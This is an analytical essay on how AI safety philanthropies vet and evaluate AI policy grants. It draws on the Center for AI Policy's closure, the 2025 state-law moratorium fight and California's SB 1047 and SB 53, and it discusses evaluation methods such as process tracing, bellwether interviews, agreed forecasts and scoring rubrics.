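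Ian David Moss, who said he knew the processes of at least three funders in effective altruism, thought they overrated the risks. In his experience, they judged risk by overall impression, without naming specific dangers or estimating their probabilities, and almost never asked what would happen if they didn't fund a project. Bergal agreed that it would be nice to quantify risks for every application, but because her time was limited, she preferred to do it only for projects with an unusually large upside. She couldn't remember rejecting any of those. This is sensible, but a project whose upside she underestimated at first glance would never get the analysis that might have changed her mind.

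### Vetoes and outside advice

Hilton suspected that outside experts could collectively block almost any policy grant. In a hypothetical case where each expert independently objects to 40% of policy projects and any objection blocks a grant, one expert would let through 60% of projects, but three would let through only 0.6³, or about 22%. The fund would then be much stricter than any of its advisers.

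Habryka doubted that this happened much, because the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts. In the example, two experts would let 36% through. But he acknowledged that in policy and biosecurity, an expert's negative opinion usually meant no grant. On reflection, he thought the managers might also be consulting more experts about policy grants than about others.

Bergal relied heavily on such advice for borderline cases. People in policy knew things she didn't, and a badly run project could hurt their work too, so she thought they deserved a say. She weighted their opinions by how much she trusted their judgement. But they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the choice of advisers made a big difference.

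In hundreds of hours of discussion, Habryka had seen the same disagreement. Most people he talked to were pessimistic about most kinds of policy work but optimistic about one particular kind. Linchuan Zhang, another of the fund's managers, said this was largely true of alignment research too, and Habryka agreed. Both thought people in biosecurity agreed more about what would help, and Zhang considered biosecurity policy much less confusing than AI policy. If they were right, some of the difficulty in evaluating AI policy grants comes from AI rather than from politics, and it affects alignment grants too.

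The two sides disagreed even about whether any policy grant had worked. Habryka, one of the managers of the fund that had paid for Hilton's grant, didn't think there had been any real policy successes for the long-term future. Hilton, who admitted his bias, replied that his parliamentary group had improved how the British government manages risk. Habryka apparently saw no success there, even though the grant was unusually well documented, with impact reports, independent reviews and a published critique.

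When Hilton returned to the thread three weeks later, he thought he and Bergal had talked past each other. He said there were plenty of proposals to promote and pointed to a database of more than 250. But he agreed with her that AI policy work, at least in Britain, had very little chance of reducing the risk from AI. None of the applications he knew of had focused on AI, while many of those Bergal remembered rejecting had done so. They were partly arguing about different projects, so their dispute is weaker evidence about AI policy in particular.

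Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, broadly sided with Bergal. Hilton replied that he broadly agreed with her too, since he and Bergal had both said that the fund applied a much higher bar to direct policy work, though the two still disagreed about whether it should.

In 2024 a member of the fund's team said that another reason it made few AI policy grants was that few people applied. This wasn't clearly bad, because newcomers could join one of the many good AI policy organisations instead of seeking a grant to work alone. The fund's association with effective altruism also made it hard to publicise the policy grants it did make, and it often referred applicants to other funders. The high bar may itself have caused the shortage of applications. Hilton had advised policy applicants in 2022 to stop applying, and some who had never read his post may have given up after a rejection.

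### What secrecy does to vetting

According to Habryka, nearly all policy applicants to the fund asked it not to publish a description of their grant. The managers often referred the good applicants to private funders. Hazell considered many of Coefficient Giving's best successes too sensitive to describe, so when he wrote about its successes in March 2026, he relied on a few well-known examples.

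Hazell had worked on governance and policy, but his most detailed example was a training programme for alignment researchers, now called MATS. It got its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student-run side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. Those figures don't measure how much safer AI has become, but a sceptic could check many of them by looking people up.

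A confidential success is harder to check, such as when a policy group persuades a senator's staff to add a safety clause to a bill and promises never to mention it.

The funder leaves the grant out of its public list, and the group can't take credit for the clause. People who rely on public information will therefore underestimate how much policy work is going on. In the 2022 thread, one commenter thought longtermist funders had paid for very little of it. The commenter conceded the point after Habryka replied that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had received Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then, and that he knew of at least $20 million for other policy projects.

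When the group applies for more money, the investigator can ask only the few people who know about the clause: the group, the senator's staff and perhaps an ally or two. The group probably chooses whom the investigator meets, the staff have good reason to be polite, and the ally may be applying to the same funder.

When a policy group tells a funder about its influence in confidence, nobody else can correct the account. A former aide might remember that the senator had planned to add the clause anyway, but the aide never hears the group's claim, so a weak group can escape criticism. Secrecy can also hurt a good group. If a rival tells the investigator that the group offended an important committee chair, the group may never hear about it and so have no chance to defend itself.

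Finally, donors have to trust the grantmaker's account, and much of its track record in choosing policy groups will also consist of confidential successes.

Some donors don't extend that trust. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) states 80% confidence that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, and adopts a rule of thumb against giving to anything it had funded. A commenter found this bizarre and asked why the funder's approval should count as strong evidence against a group. The commenter had a point. A funder with no judgement would choose good and bad groups alike, so its approval would not be evidence either way, and it would count against a group only if the funder did worse than chance. But because so many of the results are confidential, neither the donor nor the commenter could easily have shown the other how good the funder's record was.

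Funders and applicants can have good reasons for secrecy. Bergal withheld the names of people who had given her unfavourable information about an applicant because she wanted to protect their privacy, and they would probably have been less frank if they had expected to be named. Policy groups also need to protect their relationships with officials. Habryka, however, thought the need for secrecy was at least some evidence that policy projects were adversarial, and one reason to be more sceptical of them. Keeping an official's confidence can therefore make an applicant's work both harder to verify and more suspect to funders.

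Zvi Mowshowitz gives almost the opposite advice to donors who know the people involved well enough to judge their work. He suggests that these donors get more excited about work that others find hard to judge. The best opportunities that everyone can recognise have probably been funded already, so the ones that still need money are mostly those that others passed over. This advice could help a donor who used to be a Senate aide, but not one who knows nobody in policy.

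### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws, started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It wanted the government to require outside audits of the most advanced AI models and to have the power to block their release. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later published an account of being vetted and turned down by funders, including much of his correspondence with them.

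Green-Lowe raised money easily at first. Several donors gave six-figure sums in 2024 after a half-hour video call, and he estimated that he spent 80 hours hiring an employee but only about one hour raising the money for their salary. But by May 2025, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had all turned him down. His group had about $150,000 left and cost $133,000 a month to run, and it stopped operating within weeks.

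Green-Lowe complained that the funders gave him no scores or benchmarks, and he wanted them to publish formal criteria. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Longview wrote that Green-Lowe's group was doing good work but that its donors couldn't afford to fund all the promising opportunities in AI policy. Open Philanthropy explained in more detail that it liked the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It found the group's lobbying record better than expected, but not strong enough for the especially high bar it set for 501(c)(4) groups.

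These explanations are thin for decisions that helped close an organisation. A half-hour call was also a thin basis for a six-figure gift, and Green-Lowe didn't object to that at the time. If donors can't easily tell whether a policy group is any good, they may be too generous one year and too harsh the next.

The group could easily count its outputs, which included 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 public events. Green-Lowe also said that three offices had accepted its changes to their bills, but he wouldn't name them because that would have been a serious breach of Washington norms. None of the bills passed. A former colleague, arguing for more advocacy funding, admitted that the group didn't really know what impact it had had.

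At least one funder told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good his proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He couldn't see why this counted against him, since he argued that his bills were less likely to pass than other groups' bills but would do much more good. Suppose a modest bill has a 20% chance of passing and would be worth 50 units if passed, while an ambitious bill has a 1% chance and would be worth 1,000. Both have an expected value of 10 units, but if the ambitious bill's chance is really 0.1%, its expected value is only 1 unit. A funder has almost no way to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, so Green-Lowe and the funder could apply the same method in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

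Other people had doubts about the group itself. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and writing. One commenter suspected that donors had given readily because they knew and trusted Larsen, and had lost confidence when he left. The former colleague added that the group had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and disagreed about its direction. Several people who knew the funders blamed these failings more than general hostility to advocacy, and the colleague came to give the failings more weight. Nobody the colleague consulted thought the group had done more harm than good.

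When Green-Lowe appealed for donations, one commenter warned that an organisation rejected by every major funder is probably a bad bet, because funders know things they have reasons not to publish. Green-Lowe said he would have accepted a specific criticism, for instance that his staff had offended people, but that no funder had offered one. Another reader, who thought the group might be the best use of extra money in AI safety, considered it overnight and gave $10,000.

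The warning is reasonable, but how much weight it deserves depends on whether the funders reached their conclusions independently. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told Green-Lowe that they were not a Washington insider and had mostly deferred to people who were. If the other funders asked the same few people, the half a dozen rejections may have mostly reflected a single opinion.

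Technical groups also get vague answers. Green-Lowe quoted Apart Research, a technical AI safety group, as saying that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. Some of his complaint is therefore about how AI safety funders treat applicants in general. But a technical group can at least show other donors its papers, while Green-Lowe couldn't name the offices that had taken his advice.

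### Whether grantmakers' backgrounds matter

Green-Lowe explained his rejections by saying that most AI safety grantmakers used to be researchers, who understand research and feel comfortable funding it. During the 2022 dispute, a commenter had similarly pointed out that all four managers then listed on the Long-Term Future Fund's website had computer science degrees and none had worked in policy. The commenter added that neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or at a policy organisation. The fund's website was out of date, and Bergal replied that the fund had recently taken on Rebecca Kagan, who had experience in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns.

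In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure the imbalance. He went through the public profiles of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person who was definitely an expert in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of one each:

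1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5 experts

He counted researchers by the same method. The 15 people with a research background counted fully, and the five borderline cases and three people from the last group counted as half each, for a total of 19, or 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and inferred that grantmakers were funding people like themselves.

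The ratio depends on how he treated the borderline cases, some of which were unfilled jobs at Longview. If all five count fully as advocates, the ratio falls to 2.2, and if they all count as researchers, it rises to 8.6. Some of his other choices raised the number of researchers. He included recent graduates, and where he couldn't tell who handled governance grants, he counted every grant evaluator, including people who may have judged only technical proposals. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. But researchers outnumber advocates on any of these counts, so his basic observation seems sound.

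It is much less clear that the funders' backgrounds explain their decisions. In a young field made up mostly of researchers, many grantmakers and applicants would be researchers even if nobody was biased. Some of the same funders supported other advocacy groups while rejecting this one. Habryka, the most sceptical manager in the 2022 dispute, had spent hundreds of hours arguing about policy work with people in the field, so he can't have dismissed it just because it was unfamiliar.

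Zhang said in weeatquince's thread that he had more of a forecasting background than the fund's other managers but was no keener on forecasting grants. Similarly, someone with political experience might be harder on policy applicants, having seen more campaigns fail. Zhang also worried that none of the managers had done much alignment research. Specialists weren't judging the technical applicants either, although a manager who is unsure about a technical paper can send it to a specialist.

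Hiring someone who knows politics solves only part of the problem. Jordan Schneider, who wanted the fund to make such a hire, warned that policy covers many subjects. A person who knows Congress may have no contacts in the federal agency that a proposal concerns, and may be no help with a proposal for another country. Zhang replied that this made good evaluators harder to find. Alignment researchers specialise too, but a specialist in another country can read the same paper. Only a few people know whether a particular committee's staff take a lobbyist seriously.

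Funders consult people in Washington, but Green-Lowe thought too many of these advisers were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had only recently moved there. He also thought grantmakers could ignore their advice without explaining why. He based this on private conversations, so outsiders can't check it.

Several funders read his criticisms before he published them and corrected factual errors, but in his view none of them answered his main criticism. One grant manager warned that making such complaints public could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. The two largest funders he had approached were already recruiting such people by then. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned down his group, and Longview advertised for a US AI policy specialist in June.

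### Too few grantmakers

Grantmakers of any background are scarce. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including managers, advisers and people in similar jobs. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He also expected the field to direct more than $1 billion that year, which would be about $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60.

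While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved money get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had reason to stress the shortage. But if he is right, a rejection may be weak evidence about the applicant's quality. It may not even reflect the grantmaker's opinion, since some donors have firm preferences about what they won't fund.

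The blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell answered that senior people who could manage others and set a strategy were much harder to find. Funders are also slow to give new staff authority over large sums. He said a manager can review a researcher's work before it goes out, but a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgement as easily. So funders have the same trouble evaluating their own staff as they have evaluating policy groups. He thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly.

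Hazell's figures don't separate policy from technical grants, but a shortage of time probably hurts policy applicants more, since the Long-Term Future Fund had found some grants close to policy unusually slow to evaluate. An investigator also has to convince senior colleagues, who usually know far less about the area. When a lobbying group's results are confidential, those colleagues may have little evidence besides the investigator's account.

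Coefficient's pause of its open call for AI governance proposals freed staff to develop their own projects, which may well produce better grants. Hazell had found that even a week spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities, and grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team also spend much of their time soliciting proposals. But anyone could answer the open call. When staff look for someone to run a project, they tend to start with people they know or can easily ask about, so they may never consider a capable policy group that nobody in that circle has heard of.

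## Methods for judging policy grants, applied to recent AI laws

Even a funder with too few staff can pick a handful of its policy grants and try to work out what they achieved. Evaluators can do this without studying dozens of bills. Some methods reconstruct how a single decision came about, and others rely on what the funder and the grantee write down before the work starts. Recent fights over AI laws are good test cases because so many people have claimed credit for the results.

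### Process tracing and contribution analysis

In process tracing, the evaluator lists the possible explanations for an event, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that only one of them predicts. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the evaluator choose between them, however much of it there is.

Suppose a think tank claims to have supplied a clause in a bill, and an evaluator looks for similar wording in the think tank's earlier documents. To use invented numbers, the evaluator might have a 95% chance of finding it if the claim is true and a 50% chance if the claim is false, because many groups make similar proposals. Finding similar wording would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.9, while finding none would cut those odds to a tenth of what they were. Evaluators call this a "hoop test" because almost every true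 claim passes it, but so do many false ones.

A "smoking gun" is the opposite kind of evidence. An email in which the bill's drafter asks to copy the paragraph might turn up for 30% of true claims and 3% of false ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten, while not finding it lowers them by only about a quarter. The funder in the earlier example needed 82 votes for evidence that strong. But the email would show only that the think tank supplied the clause, not that the bill needed its help to pass.

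The Canadian evaluator John Mayne devised contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. An evaluator using it writes out the steps by which the grant was supposed to produce the outcome, checks whether each step happened, and looks for other influences that could explain the outcome. The result is a judgement about whether the grantee probably helped, rather than an estimate of how much it contributed. The evaluator can also use process tracing to examine the most doubtful steps.

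### Who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. 80,000 Hours counts the campaign against the ban among the influential work that relied on philanthropy, so a funder might reasonably ask what effect the money had.

The campaign against the AI moratorium was large. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen had collected more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June, according to *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025). Two weeks later, a wider alliance had over 60,000, according to *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (Common Sense Media, 2025). Encode AI (2025) said it had helped lead more than 140 organisations against the ban,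 and Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers as opponents.

After the Senate rejected the moratorium on AI regulation 99-1, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credited a large coalition, including its own members, who had called their senators. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who had championed the moratorium, blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he left out the many Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him.

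The petitions and Encode's letter were public by Saturday 28 June, but the ban still looked likely to pass on Monday morning, so an evaluator would learn more from what changed that day. On Sunday, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most outspoken Republican critic, had agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and was meant to spare laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices and likenesses. By 8pm on Monday she had withdrawn her support for the compromise, and an hour later she filed the amendment that removed the ban.

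There are two main explanations for Blackburn's reversal. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* emphasises an analysis that LawAI, a legal think tank, produced on Sunday night. LawAI found that the new text might not protect the laws she cared about, and advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. A statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation referred readers to the analysis and explained that states would have to prove that their laws did not place an "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

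Nguyen gives the other explanation in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge. On Monday morning Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts a political show, began urging his audience to call their senators. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who had persuaded him to do it, claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she backed out. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result.

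The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation:

- Bannon announced Blackburn's reversal two hours before she did. This shows that he was in touch with her, but she might have told an ally about a decision she had made for other reasons.
- Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. A senator's office would probably say that whether or not it was true.
- An official at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, endorsed Bannon and Davis's account. He had little reason to give the credit to outsiders, but he may not have known what changed Blackburn's mind.
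- Blackburn said that the compromise could let tech companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had the same three complaints, while a letter from Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation appealed on behalf of children, creators and Americans of all backgrounds. But a conservative senator hardly needed Davis to remind her of conservatives.

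The two explanations may also be connected. On Monday morning, hours after LawAI's analysis, Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. Nguyen doesn't report where he got that idea. If he got it from the analysis, LawAI helped set off the campaign that is the rival explanation. An evaluator could ask Davis where he got the idea and ask Blackburn's staff when they first saw the analysis. A message showing that the staff had forwarded it to Blackburn before she spoke to Bannon would be nearly conclusive evidence of LawAI's influence.

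The 99 votes are a poor guide to how close the result was. By Nguyen's account, Blackburn and two other Republicans joined the Democrats to make a 50–50 tie, and a fourth Republican, Susan Collins, then gave them a majority. An amendment fails on a tie, so without Blackburn they would have needed someone else. Neil Chilson, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, said that once the ban was lost, party leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite Republicans, and that the real margin was very close. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary that welcomed the result, accepts his explanation. A funder who took the 99 votes at face value might conclude that the ban never had a chance and that the campaign against it was unnecessary.

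### Sharing the credit

Suppose that LawAI and Bannon both influenced Blackburn. In this invented example, she had a 20% chance of withdrawing from the deal with neither of them, 80% with either one alone, and 85% with both. Removing either one would have lowered the chance by only five points, but together they raised it by 65, so it is hard to divide the credit between them.

Splitting the 65 points evenly and crediting each with 32.5 might be fair, but it would give the wrong number for a funder deciding whether to support LawAI, because Bannon's show doesn't depend on AI safety donors. The grant added five points if he would have campaigned anyway, and all 65 if he campaigned only because of LawAI's analysis. Finding out what prompted Davis's phone call to Bannon is therefore more useful to the funder than working out how to divide the credit fairly.

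The funder also has to decide what it can infer about its grantees from the victory. The Transformer article gives AI safety groups a lot of credit for building the coalition, but describes the result as a victory more for opponents of big tech companies than for AI safety. Its writer thought a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* observes that hardly anyone voiced fears of catastrophe during the fight. A funder may not care which argument worked, as long as states stayed free to regulate extreme risks. But it shouldn't assume that the same groups could win without allies who care about children or copyright.

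### Pre-emption after the vote

Supporters of a national standard kept trying to override state AI laws with federal law, which is known as pre-emption. In December 2025 they failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, although Trump had endorsed the idea. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits much the same coalition with this second defeat. The defeat is evidence that the opposition was broad and did not depend on one analysis or one senator. The two defeats aren't fully comparable, because a defence bill normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, while the budget bill needed only a simple majority.

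Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader opposing a bill on advanced AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The defeat of the moratorium had left Utah free to pass such a law, but the state did not pass one that year.

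A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years and imposed federal safety duties on the largest developers. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, is more limited. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Act's Democratic co-author was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In December, people were still arguing about whether Congress should override state laws at all (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

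The 2025 campaign helped secure at least 17 months in which no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The value of that time depends largely on the laws states passed during it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The most important of those laws for AI safety funders was California's SB 53, which followed the failure of an earlier bill, SB 1047. The state legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The groups that formally sponsored it included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a grantee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes it as a narrow bill that large parts of the tech industry nonetheless fought as hard as they could. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September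 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise him on what to do instead.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. A funder's opinion of the money spent on SB 1047 might have changed several times:

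| Date | Event | What a funder might have concluded about SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill | The campaign failed |
| June 2025 | His experts recommend more transparency from AI developers | The campaign put the subject on his agenda |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | The campaign led to a weaker law a year later |
| June 2026 | A federal draft uses similar terms but would freeze state laws on AI development | The campaign influenced Congress, but its result in California may not last |
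| November 2026 | A revised federal bill would override only weaker state laws | The stricter parts of California's law may survive |

A funder that made a one-year grant at the start of 2024 would have considered renewing it just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. With a two-year grant, it would have decided just after he signed SB 53. The funder could have reached opposite verdicts on the same group for the same work. Journalists have this problem over shorter periods. On the Monday of the moratorium fight, Transformer's writer complained publicly that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight, and the groups won the moratorium fight within 24 hours.

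Many vetoed bills never come back, so not every defeat lays the groundwork for a later victory. In this case, process tracing supports the connection, because each step from SB 1047 to SB 53 is public and the second bill is hard to explain without the first. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first version of SB 53 included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both of which had been in SB 1047. Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans after Newsom's experts had reported, and Newsom had turned to those experts because of SB 1047.

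It is much less clear whether California would have had a similar law anyway, and the documents can't settle the question. By 2025 several AI companies were publishing safety plans voluntarily, which made it easier to require them. A more modest bill might have passed in 2024, in which case the campaign for SB 1047 delayed the law by a year.

The federal draft of June 2026 shows some of SB 53's later influence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a "frontier AI framework". It defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has the same phrase and the same three figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

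This is strong evidence that they borrowed from California. To credit a grantee, a funder would still have to find out who first suggested the wording, which could have been a sponsor, Wiener's staff, one of the experts or an AI company. Even then, the evidence would show influence on the bill's wording, not on its chances of passing. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, so a grantee's wording could have ended up in a bill that undid its work.

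A funder that supported both campaigns could easily count SB 53 twice, by crediting the law to the groups that sponsored it and again to those that defeated the moratorium three months earlier. The moratorium's defeat also wasn't strictly necessary for SB 53. Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have lost access to a $500 million fund, and California might have chosen to go without the money.

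### Asking insiders

Public documents can't show whose advice a legislator trusts, so evaluators also ask people who might know. In a bellwether interview, the evaluator talks to influential people, such as legislators, senior staff and journalists, and tells them only the general subject beforehand. Julia Coffman and Ehren Reed, who helped develop the method, advise that at least half of the interviewees should have no special involvement in the issue. The evaluator asks which proposals they think will advance and whose views matter. If they bring up the grantee's proposal without prompting, it has probably spread beyond the grantee's allies.

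The results are easiest to interpret if the evaluator repeats the interviews. Suppose that two of 20 people mention licensing AI developers before a grant and eight of another 20 mention it a year later. Even this large increase just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and news coverage could have caused it. The evaluator could check by asking about another AI proposal that no grantee had promoted. If interest in both rose equally, the grantee probably wasn't the reason.

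Bellwether interviews are better at detecting public influence than private influence. The staffers and lobbyists who credited Bannon and Davis were trying to follow the votes in real time, and they could hardly have missed a campaign that flooded the Senate with calls. They were less likely to know who had written a legal analysis that other groups passed to Senate leaders. A funder who relied on their accounts might have given LawAI no credit.

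A funder can also call legislative staff and ask about a grantee. Jack Lewars, whose firm Ultra Philanthropy advises large donors, finds this surprisingly effective. But staff may praise a group just to be polite. In the earlier example, where 60% of drafters praised a good group and 20% praised a useless one, about six conversations provided 10 to 1 evidence that the group was good. If politeness raised those figures to 70% and 50%, it would take about 28 conversations to get evidence that strong, and there may not be 28 people who know the answer.

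Evaluators can learn more from legislative staff by asking specific questions. An aide can call a group "very helpful" out of politeness, but if the group had no influence, the aide would have to invent an answer to "What did you change after you spoke to them?" The evaluator can then compare the answer with earlier drafts of the bill. Staff may still hide a group's influence, since few want to admit to an evaluator that a lobbyist wrote their boss's amendment.

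### Forecasts agreed in advance

Lewars thinks donors make policy work harder to judge than it needs to be by not saying beforehand what would count as success. In 2026 he proposed that the donor and grantee agree in writing on a handful of indicators before any money is sent, and that the grantee estimate the probability of achieving each one. They would score the list once a year and keep the failures on it. He expects this to take the grantee about half a day. Lewars earns money from advising donors, and he recommends that those who give more than $1 million a year hire an expert to do this, but a donor can try the basic plan without one.

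Lewars describes a grantee that told one of his clients it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20% had taken effect, even in part. Lewars acknowledges that four out of 20 could be a good or a bad result, depending on whether the four were important and whether governments would have adopted them anyway. A think tank could reach 100% by recommending what a government had already decided to do. But the client had asked for neither number in advance, so the grantee could report the more flattering one.

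Lewars gives a better example, a plan he helped a climate advocacy group write in 2025. The group made three forecasts that the donor could easily check: a 25% chance that it would protect a subsidy for federal energy loans, a 60% chance that it would keep a tax credit available to advanced geothermal and nuclear projects until at least 2029, and a 65% chance that Congress would pass a bipartisan bill on permits.

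One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and its result. A result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that the group lost the loan subsidy but got the other two. Its score would be:

((0.25 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) / 3 = 0.115

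This is a good score, but other invented results show what it leaves out:

| Invented result | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Tax credit and permit bill succeed, loan subsidy fails | 0.115 |
| Only the tax credit succeeds | 0.215 |
| All three succeed | 0.282 |
| All three fail | 0.282 |

The group would get the same score for winning everything as for losing everything. The tie is exact because these three forecasts add up to 1.5, half of the three possible successes. Whatever the forecasts, though, the Brier score measures how accurately a group predicts outcomes, not whether it helped cause them. If leaders of both parties agreed on the permit bill without ever hearing of the group, its score would be the same.

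Lewars wants donors to pay attention to calibration, which means that about 60% of a group's 60% forecasts should come true. Funders can plan more easily with a group that knows its own chances, and such a group is less likely to mislead them. But calibration takes many forecasts to measure. By the formula used earlier for bills, a funder would need about 28 forecasts of 60% to get 10 to 1 evidence that only 40% of them were coming true, rather than 60%. A group that made seven such forecasts a year would take four years to produce that many.

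A funder could try to measure a group's effect by asking for a second probability, the chance of success if the group did nothing. A group that claimed to raise a bill's chance from 60% to 65% would be claiming credit for five percentage points. But nobody can check the 60% against an outcome once the group has acted. An independent forecaster could at least estimate it without the group's incentive to understate the bill's chances.

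The plan can also go out of date. An AI policy group that wrote one in January 2025 probably wouldn't have listed defeating the federal moratorium that the House passed in May. A rigid funder would then have penalised the group for dropping its agreed targets to work on the most urgent fight of the year. The funder and the group could solve this by adding new targets during the year, as long as they date them and keep the old ones.

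Vague targets are harder to judge. The climate group gave itself a 75% chance of laying the groundwork for a later permit bill if the first one failed and Democrats controlled the House. Unless the plan defines "groundwork", almost any failure could count as a success. A private foundation would also have to avoid making the passage of a named bill the purpose of a grant, because of lobbying rules.

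Lewars regards a refusal to set clear targets as a serious warning sign. That is probably fair for a group that publishes reports or runs training. But a group that privately advises a few officials might refuse because a leaked list of targets would embarrass those officials. The funder could offer to hold the list itself and see whether the group still objects.

A funder would learn more by using the same forecasting plan for a technical grant. A laboratory might forecast a 40% chance that its method will halve the rate at which a model deceives users on an agreed test. If the method succeeds, the funder learns something about the laboratory's work, whereas the passage of a bill may show only that the policy group is good at predicting Congress.

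### Rubrics and countable results

Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after the main funders turned it down, wants funders to make their criteria explicit too. Before he worked on AI, he spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges used a written rubric that listed the points available for each criterion. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The organisers published the scores, so applicants could see why they had won or lost.

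Green-Lowe would let AI funders overrule the total if they explained why in writing. Otherwise, he argues, they can't tell whether they are choosing the best projects or the ones they happen to like. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers rated each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. But they had no shared criteria for choosing a rating, so an applicant who scored 2.5 would not have known what to improve.

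He thinks that funders can afford the work. He estimated that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance and that foundations typically spend 11% to 15% of their budgets on administration. By his calculation, a twentieth of that overhead would provide at least $600,000 a year for designing and explaining rubrics. Smaller donors could run a single grant round by hiring an analyst for three months, which he estimated would cost about $50,000.

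He suggests judging advocacy groups by counting their meetings with politicians, the events that politicians attend, favourable mentions in the mainstream press, endorsements in congressional press releases, and changes to bills, weighted by importance. For work on agencies and courts, a funder could count changes to draft regulations and judges' citations of a group's legal briefs.

One grantmaker objected that groups would just aim for high numbers, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could add points for the quality of meetings. He compared a good rubric to a food safety checklist, which restaurants can't easily satisfy without cleaning their kitchens.

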